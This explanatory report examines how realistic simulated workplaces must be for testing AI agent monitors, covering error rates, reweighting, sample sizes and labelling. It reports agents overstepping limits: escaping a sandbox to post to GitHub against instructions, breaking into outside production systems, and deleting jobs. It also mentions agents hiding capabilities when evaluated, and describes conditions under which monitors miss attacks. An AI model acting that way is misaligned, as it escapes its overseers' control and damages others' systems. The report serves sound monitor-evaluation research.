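# How realistic must simulated environments be for testing AI agent monitors?

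## AI agent monitors and the simulations used to test them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or an email account. The companies that build the most capable models increasingly rely on agents for their own work, including safety research and training new models. This gives the agents access to systems where they could do serious damage. A monitor is a system, usually another AI model, that reads an agent's activity and scores it or flags it as suspicious.

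Ideally, a developer would measure how good a monitor is by counting the real cases of misbehaviour it caught and missed. Few such cases exist, and outsiders rarely see the records of them. Most tests therefore use simulated environments: made-up workplaces, codebases or sets of tools in which an agent acts, or appears to act. These tests produce error rates that look precise, but how well they predict the monitor's performance in real use depends on how realistic the simulation was. "Realistic" has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

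### From the agent's work to a human reviewer

A monitor works on a transcript, the record of one agent run, which includes the instructions, the messages, every tool call and what each tool returned. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a run in which an internal model worked on a public benchmark, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's own instructions tell entrants to submit results on the public code site GitHub. The agent spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox that should have kept it from reaching outside systems, then followed the benchmark's instructions and posted to GitHub. Much of a transcript like this is ordinary engineering. The misbehaviour is in a handful of tool calls, and the GitHub post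 looks wrong only to a reader who remembers the instruction about Slack.

Suppose that transcript now goes to an offline monitor, which reads the record after the agent has acted and so cannot block anything. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the process. A separate model reviews the transcript and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then examine the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond. Flagging usually depends on a score. The monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, return a written explanation and a score, and any transcript that scores at or above a threshold chosen by the developer is flagged. If the threshold is 70 and the GitHub transcript scores 85, it goes to the human reviewers. With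 a score of 60, it would be stored and probably nobody would read it.

Pipelines in use have more stages than this. In an April 2026 account of the risks from its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes two monitors. One reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the prompts the agent received. A second stage filters out common sources of false alarms, discarding 95% of the flags from the prompt-reading monitor, and summarises what remains. Researchers then review about 50 transcripts a week by hand and escalate the worrying ones.

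OpenAI's newer monitor reads the transcript while the agent is still working. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI built it because every step in a long run can look acceptable even when the run leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. The monitor makes the same judgement as an offline monitor, about the same kind of record, but during the run instead of afterwards.

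Testing a monitor does not help with activity that never reaches it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes one of two designs in use across AI companies, in which a single strong monitor reads almost all internal coding traffic and the remainder comes mostly from bespoke or local setups. Anthropic's April design read some traffic in full and only samples of the rest, though the company later reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Even high coverage can miss dangerous activity. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that OpenAI put its unmonitored traffic at under 0.1%. Yet its monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations during which its models broke into the production systems of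 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A test of a monitor's accuracy cannot reveal such a gap, so GovAI asks companies to report separately what fraction of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and the ROC curve

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a monitor on 1,100 transcripts. Of these, 100 contain misbehaviour and the other 1,000 are benign, meaning the monitor should not flag them. The developer tries two thresholds.

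| | Transcripts | Flagged at threshold 70 | Flagged at threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving | 100 | 80 | 92 |
| Benign | 1,000 | 10 | 60 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of misbehaving transcripts that the monitor flags. At threshold 70 it is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of benign transcripts that the monitor flags, which at the same threshold is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Lowering the threshold to 50 without changing the monitor itself catches 12 more misbehaving transcripts but also adds 50 false alarms, so the detection rate rises to 92% and the false alarm rate to 6%.

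A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the monitor's detection rate, on the vertical axis, against its false alarm rate, on the horizontal axis, at every threshold. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the monitor flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. Random scoring would produce the diagonal between these corners, and a better monitor's curve lies closer to the top left. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen transcript containing misbehavior scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

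The area under the ROC curve can make a monitor look more useful than it is, because a developer can use only the far left of the curve, where false alarms are rare. At 100,000 benign transcripts a week, a false alarm rate of 1% produces 1,000 flags, far more than a team that reads 50 can handle without further filtering. In live monitoring, false alarms can also interrupt users. OpenAI made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been tuning them to interrupt users less often without weakening them.

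Both rates are defined relative to the ground truth, meaning what each transcript actually contains. A test can use only the label, "misbehaving" or "benign", that a person or program assigned to each transcript, and these labels can be wrong.

Published figures also need some care because the detection rate and the false alarm rate often come from different material. Anthropic reports that its prompt-reading monitor flagged 100% of a set of synthetic transcripts showing dangerous or scheming behaviour, and 1% of monitored internal traffic. The first figure is a detection rate, but the second is not strictly a false alarm rate, since nobody has established the ground truth for all that traffic. If a fraction *p* of the traffic is misbehaving, the share flagged is *pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*, where *D* is the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate. If *p* is one in ten thousand, the first term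 is negligible and the flagged share is very nearly *F*. When misbehaviour is that rare, real traffic can give a decent estimate of the false alarm rate but almost no information about the detection rate.

A monitor's detection rate also varies between datasets. Anthropic's other monitor, which reads only the agent's output, flagged 96% of transcripts chosen for stealthiness from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents attempt a harmful side task alongside their assigned one. It flagged 72% of synthetic passages of agent reasoning. Anthropic attributes the lower rate to the monitor sometimes passing over a harmful action that the agent considers and then rejects. Whether a rejected idea should count as misbehaviour is partly a question of how to label the data.

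### What companies report about their monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both test offline monitoring with what GovAI calls synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions a misaligned model might take. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything about its offline monitoring, and it finds the two companies' reporting insufficient. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags attacks, but how often attacks reach a person matters more, since later filters can discard flagged transcripts. OpenAI reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. This is weak evidence if employees notice only blatant cases, because the comparison leaves out any cases that both they and the monitor missed.

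The closest available estimate for the later stages comes from a very small trial. Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage passed on four of them. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to over 99%. Anthropic says it regularly updates the filters in this stage without measuring the effect on detection. In two incidents during real use, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and both times the monitor raised a flag that the rest of the pipeline did not surface.

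GovAI wants companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers then escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It says the two shares are informative only if synthetic attacks resemble real ones, and recommends that companies make sure they do. In the summary of its report, GovAI does not specify in what ways they must be similar.

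### Why the tests use simulation

The most basic reason to test monitors in simulations is that serious misbehaviour is rare in real use. After OpenAI restored access to its long-running model under the new safeguards, it observed no serious circumvention of them over several weeks. That result can't be used to estimate a detection rate, because either no serious circumvention occurred or nobody noticed it. If one transcript in 100,000 contained serious misbehaviour, collecting 100 examples would take about ten million transcripts. Somebody would also have to search the unflagged transcripts to find the cases the monitor missed.

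Production logs, the records of real use of a deployed AI system, are also private. They contain trade secrets and other sensitive material, and outside evaluators have seen them only under special arrangements. Charnock and colleagues describe two such arrangements. In March 2026, one staff member from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic probing part of its internal monitoring. That summer, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident and went through roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000, and they estimated that the transcripts were still missing around 10% of the agents' activity. A company could build a copy of its systems for outsiders to use, but they would struggle to verify its accuracy, and the originals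 change constantly.

Tests can also damage real systems. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues also report that models compromised the production systems of three organisations from Anthropic evaluation machines misconfigured with live internet access, and that one of Meta's models got into another company's systems during a test. Deliberately provoking an agent to misbehave on real infrastructure, to see whether the monitor detects it, would risk the same kind of damage.

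### From written transcripts to live deployment

Test transcripts differ in how much of their content comes from a working system. At one extreme, a model writes the whole transcript, including the user's request, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the tools' replies. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes such a pipeline for training agents, in which no tools run. A model first screens example transcripts for quality. A prompt then limits the generator to a set of valid actions, the generator writes a complete new transcript in a single call, and fixed rules check its structure. The STRIDE transcripts in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* are also written entirely by models, but a discriminator, a model asked to tell simulated transcripts from real ones, also gives feedback for the next attempt.

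In a more realistic setup, a real agent makes its own choices while a tool simulator, another AI model, invents the tools' output, including the files and emails the agent reads. The same paper's Gloom transcripts come from this setup. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026), a paper about training data for coding models, names low cost as the main advantage of simulating environments with a model and extensive hallucination as the danger. A simulator might list a file at one step and report twenty steps later that it doesn't exist.

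In a working sandbox, software produces the tool outputs, so an agent that runs a command gets what the command really returns, including any error messages. ControlArena, which supplies the test data in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring*, has agents work in code sandboxes of this kind. Building and maintaining such an environment takes considerable engineering, and the company described in the scenario, including its staff and deadlines, may still be fictional.

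Replaying production records bases a test on real events. OpenAI tested its new monitor by rebuilding a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved and running the model in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity, though it gives no counts. It also cautions that a replayed run may not repeat the original misbehaviour, partly because of chance and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect.

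Testing a monitor on live deployment avoids the errors that come from simulating it, but the transcripts don't come labelled. Someone who writes a transcript for a test knows what was supposed to happen in it, whereas with live traffic, developers know only what an investigation can establish afterwards. More realistic test material usually leaves developers less certain which transcripts the monitor should have flagged, so they can't choose material on realism alone.

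### Four meanings of realism

People who call a simulation realistic may mean that an engineer, or a model acting as a discriminator, can examine a transcript and find no signs that it was simulated. STRIDE's feedback loop is meant to produce this kind of realism.

Realism can also mean that a collection of simulated transcripts statistically matches a collection of real ones. *SynAE* (2026) is a framework for checking synthetic data used to evaluate tool-calling agents. It divides each transcript in a real dataset and a synthetic one into instructions and responses, tool calls with their inputs, and final text, then measures how well the synthetic set replicates and extends the characteristics of the real one. A set can lack this kind of realism even if each transcript passes inspection by itself, for example if it contains far too many short tasks.

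A third meaning of realism is that the agent behaves in the simulation as it would in deployment. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a capable agent may detect that it is being evaluated or monitored and change its behaviour or hide its capabilities. Such detection is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the agent states it. This kind of realism applies only when an agent actually acts in the simulation, because a transcript written entirely by one model has no agent whose behaviour could differ.

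Finally, a simulation can be realistic in the sense that the monitor gives the same scores in it as it would in deployment. Monitor tests are meant to predict those scores. At each threshold the developer might use, the detection rate and the false alarm rate should both be the same in the simulation as in deployment. Matching ROC curves would not be enough. If every transcript scored ten points higher in the simulation, the curves would be identical, but a threshold of 70 in deployment would act like a threshold of 80 in the simulation, so the detection rate would be lower than the test predicted.

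In a small example published by Anthropic, adding benign activity to transcripts lowered the detection rate of its prompt-reading monitor. The monitor flagged 87% of the attacks in a difficult test set. It flagged 63% when 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) of benign activity came before each attack, and 32% when another 200,000 also came after it. Anthropic considers the last arrangement less like its own practice, in which the monitor runs many times during a single transcript.

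## How mismatches with real activity change a monitor's measured error rates

In Anthropic's example, the added benign activity was inside transcripts that also contained an attack. It lowered the detection rate but could not have affected the false alarm rate, which is measured only on transcripts without misbehaviour. For any monitor with a fixed threshold, replacing every attack in a test with a subtler one does not change the false alarm rate, and replacing the benign tasks does not change the detection rate. Evaluators therefore need to check the realism of the attacks and the benign tasks separately, because realistic office work is no evidence that the attacks are realistic.

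Anthropic used separate data to measure false alarms and missed detections when it tested the monitor behind auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and blocks actions the user hasn't authorised. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from the company's employees. It caught 83% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and about 94% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

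The 11-point gap may not be due to simulation alone, because the two sets also contain different kinds of misbehaviour. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. User consent may hardly be in question when an agent attempts to leak data. The 52 real cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they are not a random sample and leave out anything nobody noticed.

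Medical researchers have long dealt with the same separation between false positives and misses. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* explains that a test's false positives depend on which other conditions the patients without the disease have, while its misses depend partly on how severe the disease is in the patients who have it.

Tests separate two groups less cleanly when the condition they detect is a matter of degree. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) simulated a test for a disease defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. With 20% of people ill and many of them near the cut-off, the test detected 85% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy people. When the ill and the healthy were well separated, the figures rose to 98% and 99%. Researchers can create this separation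 by recruiting patients from a hospital and healthy people from the community. A monitor test that takes blatant attacks from one source and routine work from another has the same flaw, because it includes few of the borderline cases on which monitors make mistakes.

### A lifelike simulation with the wrong mix of work

Suppose a company's agents do two kinds of benign work: routine coding and security administration, such as changing permissions and replacing passwords. The monitor flags 0.05% of the coding transcripts and 2% of the security ones, because benign security work looks a lot like misuse. An evaluator builds a simulation in which every transcript is perfectly lifelike, but gets the proportions of coding and security work wrong. In both columns below, the monitor reads 200,000 transcripts and catches 16 of the 20 that contain misbehaviour.

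| | Simulated mix | Real mix |
|---|---|---|
| Routine coding | 95% | 80% |
| Security administration | 5% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 0.1475% | 0.44% |
| False alarms | about 295 | about 880 |
| Precision | about 5.1% | about 1.8% |

The simulated false alarm rate is 0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.1475%. With the real proportions it is 0.80 × 0.05% + 0.20 × 2% = 0.44%, about three times as high. This lowers precision, the share of flagged transcripts that really contain misbehaviour. In real use, reviewers would open about 56 transcripts for each genuine case, while the test led them to expect about 19. Inspecting individual transcripts could not have revealed the problem.

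A monitor's false alarm rate can vary widely with the kind of material it reads. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) studied prompt-injection detectors, small classifiers that check what a tool returns for planted instructions before the agent reads it. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, two simulated agent benchmarks. An estimate based on the emails would have been too low for these tool outputs by a factor of at least 25.

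A classifier's error rates can change when the mix of cases within a class changes, even if each kind of case stays the same. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, raised this as an objection to ROC curves, which researchers valued partly for staying the same when misbehaviour, fraud or disease becomes more or less common. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that many domains don't have this problem. In an epidemic, for example, more people are infected but the infection still causes the same symptoms. They conceded the point for mobile phone fraud, because legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone only for emergencies, and the proportions of these groups can shift. Benign agent activity also includes many kinds of work,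 so it resembles the phone customers much more than the epidemic.

### Correcting the mix, and when that fails

The evaluator in the example can repair the error without generating any new transcripts. Let *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on be the monitor's false alarm rates on each kind of work in the simulation, and let *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on be the shares of those kinds in real benign activity. The corrected false alarm rate is

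*F* = *w*₁*F*₁ + *w*₂*F*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*F*ₖ

where *k* is the number of kinds and the shares add up to 1. An equivalent method is to weight each simulated transcript by its kind's real share divided by its simulated share. Each coding transcript then counts as 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84 of a transcript, and each security transcript counts as four. The evaluator needs to know only the real shares, which a company could publish without releasing a single transcript.

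Reweighting fails if the simulation omits some kind of real work, because there is no measured rate for that work to put into the formula. Suppose 1% of real benign activity consists of database migrations and the simulation has none. Depending on how often the monitor flags them, migrations could add up to one percentage point to the false alarm rate, enough to more than triple the 0.44%.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they apply a study's result to a different population. One condition for doing so, called positivity, is that every relevant kind of person in the target population also occurs in the study. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews two common responses when this condition fails. Researchers can restrict the target population to the kinds of people the study covers, but then they no longer answer the original question. Or they can ignore the characteristic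 that causes the violation, which is safe only if it has little effect on the result. For a monitor tested without database migrations, the first response would mean reporting a false alarm rate that excludes migrations. The second would mean counting migrations as coding and assuming that the false alarm rate is the same for both. Developers can instead simulate the missing work once they notice the gap.

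The formula also assumes that, within each kind, the monitor flags simulated and real transcripts at the same rate. Reweighting also magnifies chance errors. If the simulation contains 3,000 benign transcripts, only 150 of them are security administration, and a 2% false alarm rate on those means three false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%. After reweighting, the overall false alarm rate could be from about 0.12% to 1.2%, even if the coding rate is exact. An evaluator who plans to reweight should therefore simulate a much larger share of security administration than real activity contains.

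### Precision when misbehaviour is rare

The precision figures in the example are low because almost everything the monitor reads is benign. With *p*, *D* and *F* again standing for the misbehaving share, the detection rate and the false alarm rate,

precision = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this formula to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only 20 records in a million are intrusive. Even if the software catches all 20, its false alarm rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for about two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine, and Axelsson wrote that by then "no-one will bother to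 care when the alarm goes off".

The detection rate affects precision much less than the false alarm rate does. Lowering it from 100% to 70% in Axelsson's first case reduces the share of genuine alarms from about 66% to 58%. In the example with the two kinds of work, catching all 20 misbehaving transcripts instead of 16 would raise precision from 1.8% to only 2.2%. For half of the monitor's flags to be genuine, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%. For predicting the reviewers' workload, then, errors in a simulation's benign transcripts matter far more than errors in its misbehaving ones. Precision does not measure harm, though, and one of the four misbehaving transcripts that the monitor missed could matter more than the 880 wasted reviews.

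Axelsson also doubted an evaluation that had found low false alarm rates. The developers of the tested systems had received training data very similar to the final test data, so he thought the test had not sufficiently examined how well the systems suppressed false alarms. The same objection could be raised when a developer tunes a monitor on transcripts from one simulator and then measures its false alarms on more transcripts from that simulator.

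Error rates are also easy to misread when they refer to different units. Axelsson counted log records, Anthropic counted tool calls, and the example above counts whole transcripts. A longer transcript gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. In Liu's AgentDojo data, where tasks average about 3.5 tool outputs, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs but at least one output in 69.1% of the tasks. If errors were independent, auto mode's rate of 0.4% per tool call would produce at least one false alarm in about a third of sessions with 100 checked calls. A simulation with tasks shorter than real ones will therefore understate the false alarm rate per transcript, even if its rate per call is correct.

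### A bound on the error, and why it rarely helps

It would be convenient to have one number for how far a simulation is from reality, and a guarantee that the error rates can't differ by more than that. Total variation distance provides both. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over events *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

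Here *P* is the distribution of simulated benign transcripts and *Q* that of real ones. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. One possible event is that the monitor flags the transcript. Its probability under *P* is the simulated false alarm rate and under *Q* the real one, so

|*F*(simulated) − *F*(real)| ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

The same argument bounds the error in the detection rate by the distance between simulated and real misbehaviour.

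In the example, the two distributions differ only in their mix, so the distance between them is half the sum of the differences in the shares, or ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. The bound therefore allows the false alarm rates to differ by up to 15 percentage points, although the actual gap is 0.29 points. An evaluator who measured 0.1475% in the simulation could conclude only that the real rate is below about 15.1%.

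No achievable simulation is close enough to real activity for the bound to be useful at the false alarm rates developers need. Guaranteeing that a false alarm rate measured at 0.1% in simulation is at most 0.2% in real use would require a distance of at most 0.001. At that distance, even the best possible discriminator would correctly label activity as simulated or real only 50.05% of the time.

The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every possible monitor, including one that flags exactly the transcripts that are more common in reality than in the simulation. Most differences don't affect an actual monitor's output. If every simulated transcript mentions a fictional company that never appears in real logs, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any error, yet a monitor whose output doesn't depend on company names could have the same false alarm rate on both. The error can also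 be serious when the distance is tiny. If 0.3% of real transcripts contain some harmless activity that the monitor always flags, and the simulation lacks it, the distance could be as small as 0.003 while the false alarm rate rises from 0.1% in the simulation to about 0.4% in reality. Comparing the monitor's scores on real and simulated transcripts is usually more informative than comparing the transcripts themselves.

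### Differences that change a monitor's scores

Differences that a human reviewer would barely notice can change a detector's false alarm rate. Liu tested detectors on the outputs of tool calls that solve each benchmark task, re-run with no attack present so that every output was harmless. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to an AgentDojo message confirming that a password had been updated. Removing the field names from a set of AgentDojo outputs, leaving only the values, lowered PIGuard's false alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a tag stating where a piece of text came from. Changing this tag from "other" to "tool result" cut its false alarm rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%.

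These detectors are small, and formatting may be less likely to mislead a monitor built on a large language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) argues that large models are robust to unfamiliar data because they are general. The paper is mainly about probes, classifiers that need little compute and can stand in for such models, and it found that probes needed a new architecture to work well on long inputs. Long inputs can also be a problem for large models, since the detection rate of Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor fell substantially when benign activity surrounded the attacks.

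How closely honest work resembles misuse can matter more than format or length. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested guard models, which are meant to block harmful prompts, and compared how often they blocked harmful and benign ones. One guard's block rate for harmful prompts was 85 to 88 percentage points higher than for ordinary benign prompts, but only 18 to 23 points higher than for benign prompts chosen to be hard. The harmful prompts were the same in both comparisons, so the guard must have wrongly blocked the hard benign prompts over 60 points more often than the ordinary ones. A simulated workplace full of easy tasks would make such a monitor look excellent. Evaluators with limited time would do better to include honest work that is realistically hard to tell from misuse than to add details such as convincing staff names.

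### How many real transcripts are needed

A developer with access to production logs can measure the false alarm rate directly and avoid most of these problems. If a monitor reads *n* independent benign transcripts and flags none, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 3/*n*. This is because a monitor with false alarm rate *F* flags none of them with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *F* is about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 real benign transcripts with no false alarms, and a claim that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

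In practice, the developer needs more than 3,000 transcripts. A monitor with a true rate of 0.05%, below the 0.1% target, would flag one or two of 3,000 transcripts on average and has only about a 22% chance of flagging none. After one false alarm, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs about 4,700 transcripts to make the same claim. The transcripts also have to be a random sample of real work. Three thousand transcripts from one team's project may repeat the same few situations hundreds of times and provide only as much information as a much smaller sample.

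Simulated transcripts can't make up for a shortage of real ones. If the monitor flags none of 100,000 simulated benign transcripts, its false alarm rate in the simulation is almost certainly below 0.003%, but the difference between that rate and the rate on real activity is still unknown, and generating more simulated transcripts doesn't shrink it.

The same arithmetic applies to missed attacks. Auto mode's 0.4% false alarm rate was measured on 10,000 tool calls, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. Its 17% miss rate was measured on only 52 actions, with an interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Developers are therefore least able to check the simulated attacks, which are the part of the simulation they need most.

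### Ranking monitors, setting thresholds and estimating rates

A test needs the least realism when the developer only wants to choose the better of two monitors, because errors that affect both equally don't change which one ranks higher. A monitor with a lower false alarm rate on every kind of work will also have a lower overall rate under any mix of work. If each monitor does better on some kinds of work, the mix can change which one ranks higher. For example, a second monitor that flags 0.15% of coding and 0.5% of security administration would have an overall rate of 0.1675% in the simulation above, slightly worse than the first monitor's 0.1475%. With the real mix, its rate would be 0.22%, half the first monitor's.

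Liu measured how well rankings of fifteen detectors carried over between benchmarks, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. For false alarm rates on AgentDojo and τ-bench, the correlation was 0.67, so the benchmarks agreed on roughly five pairs in six. For detection it was 0.28, too low to distinguish from chance with so few detectors. Between AgentDojo and BIPIA, an older benchmark made of emails, tables and code, the detection correlation was 0.01. PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA material, came first there and thirteenth on AgentDojo. All three benchmarks are artificial, so these figures don't measure how well rankings carry over to deployment. Liu expects the detectors that raise too many false alarms on both agent benchmarks to do so in real use too, but at different absolute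 rates.

Setting a threshold also requires accurate benign scores near that threshold. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* gives an example with five benign cases for every bad one, where a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250. The same classifier is best across the whole range of costs, and only its threshold needs adjusting. That example concerns uncertain costs, but unfamiliar data can produce a similar pattern. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that some detectors still ranked attacks above benign prompts reasonably well on new data, but performed very badly when the test allowed only a few false alarms.

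The best threshold for a detector can vary widely between training runs, even when the data stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained the same detector five times with different random seeds and each time chose the threshold that worked best on validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A detector that did almost perfectly on held-out data of the kind it had trained on also flagged about a third of a set of benign, security-related prompts from public sources. Shire and Kim selected those prompts to provoke false alarms, so a third is not an estimate of the false alarm rate in deployment, but a threshold that works well on familiar data still needs checking on harder data.

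A developer with production logs can set the threshold on those instead. For a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, the developer picks the score that only one in a thousand real transcripts reaches. This needs almost no labelling because nearly all the transcripts are benign. With 10,000 transcripts, the ten highest-scoring ones determine the threshold, so somebody should read those ten in case any show genuine misbehaviour.

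Simulated transcripts must match real activity most closely when developers want to estimate an absolute error rate, because any difference that changes how often the monitor flags transcripts also changes the estimate. To estimate the false alarm rate, developers can use real transcripts instead, or at least reweight the simulated ones. They can do neither for misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet, because there are no real transcripts of it and nobody knows how common each kind would be. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that the way evaluators produce examples of misbehaviour can mislead them about how well a monitor works.

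## How simulated workplaces produce their labels, and how the labels go wrong

Evaluators who produce their own examples of misbehaviour also have to label them. They know where they put the misbehaviour, but labelling is not automatic, because they have a record of only one part of the process. Which part they record depends on the test design.

| Source of the label | What it certifies | What it can miss |
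|---|---|---|
| The instruction given to the agent | What the evaluators asked for | Agents that ignored the instruction, and misbehaviour nobody asked for |
| A program that holds all the facts | Which events took place in the simulated company | Whether a real company has such events, or how often |
| A check of the sandbox after the run | That the agent made a particular change | Failed attempts, and harm that the check does not cover |
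| An AI judge | How another model read the transcript | Whatever that model overlooks |

### Labels from instructions

The easiest method is to give half of the agents a harmful goal and label each transcript by whether its agent was given the goal. But an agent may refuse the goal, forget it or run out of steps before acting on it. Its transcript then contains only honest work but is still labeled "misbehaving".

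Misbehaviour can also disappear while a model is writing the transcript. In early runs of the STRIDE pipeline from *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, the discriminator model sometimes flagged the misbehaviour itself as unrealistic, and the model writing the transcript removed it. The researchers fixed this by telling both models to leave the misbehaviour alone. Otherwise, the revisions would have made the transcripts more realistic but their labels less accurate.

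The opposite error occurs when a transcript is labelled benign although the agent misbehaved. OpenAI's agent posted its results to GitHub although nobody had instructed it to misbehave. If a test's labels depended only on whether the agent was instructed to misbehave, that run would count as benign, and a monitor's flag on it would count as a false alarm.

### OrgForge-IT and the program that holds the facts

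*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) does not leave these decisions to language models. The benchmark tests whether models can spot insider threats, which are employees who harm their own company deliberately or through carelessness. The monitors therefore read the activity of simulated people instead of AI agents, but the labelling method would work for either.

An ordinary program runs a fictional company day by day. It tracks facts such as the state of the computer systems, each employee's stress and who works with whom, and it logs every event. Three employees behave normally until they become threats on days 5, 10 and 18. From then on, the program sets when each of them does something harmful, such as emailing company data to a personal account. A language model writes the emails and chat messages from the facts it receives, but it cannot change the log. The program then produces one file for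 the monitor, containing the company's records, and another that only the scorer sees. The scorer's file adds whether each record belongs to a threat, what kind of threat it is and which behaviour it shows. The published version covers 51 simulated days and has 2,904 records, of which 106 are true positives.

This design keeps the records consistent. If a language model wrote the company's whole history, it might date an incident to 3am in a chat thread and 9am in a ticket, and nobody could tell which was right. In OrgForge-IT, both texts come from the same logged event. Flynt contrasts this with Chimera, a simulation in which language models also plan what the employees do. A model in OrgForge-IT could presumably still invent a detail in a message, but the label would not depend on it.

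A consistent simulation can still differ from a real firm in which events occur and how often. The program has the malicious employee log in late at night on about 45% of active days, and 30% of those logins come from outside the company network. Flynt set these rates by hand. Settings like these, together with the number of threats, determine the share of true positives, 3.65%, which Flynt does not present as an estimate for real companies. A monitor's precision on this data therefore doesn't predict its precision at a firm where harmful records are rarer.

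A simulator that assigns the labels can also leak them into the records. In OrgForge-IT, every anomalous login has a field stating that no related activity should be expected afterwards, which is information a real login system would not have. Other fields link a phone call to a later login, or the last step of a data theft to the day it began. Flynt included some of these links deliberately as clues. Still, a monitor that relies on them will do worse on real logs, even when the labels are correct.

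Knowing all the facts also doesn't settle what a monitor should flag. In one scenario, an attacker phones a colleague called Chris and then logs in to Chris's account. All ten models in the benchmark connected the call to the login, but eight also judged Chris suspicious, which the scoring program counted as a false alarm. That is correct if the question is who carried out the attack, since Chris is innocent, but a security team would still want someone to check the account. The program made a clearer mistake when Flynt gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt without the official list of behaviours. The model identified Chris as the victim and cited the login after the call, but the program recorded the attack as undetected because the model's wording did not match the list.

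### Computing the right outcome

In OrgForge-IT, the program inserts the correct answer, while in AutoBuddy-Bench, code works it out from the facts. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company to test whether agents can find and complete an employee's outstanding tasks. In the paper's example, three training runs of a model finish, and the lab's rule is that only runs using the same data may be compared. Run B has the best result but used more data than the others. Code applies the rule and concludes that the employee should promote Run A, the best of the comparable runs. Language models write the company's documents, and the agent must find the relevant facts in them and in the other records.

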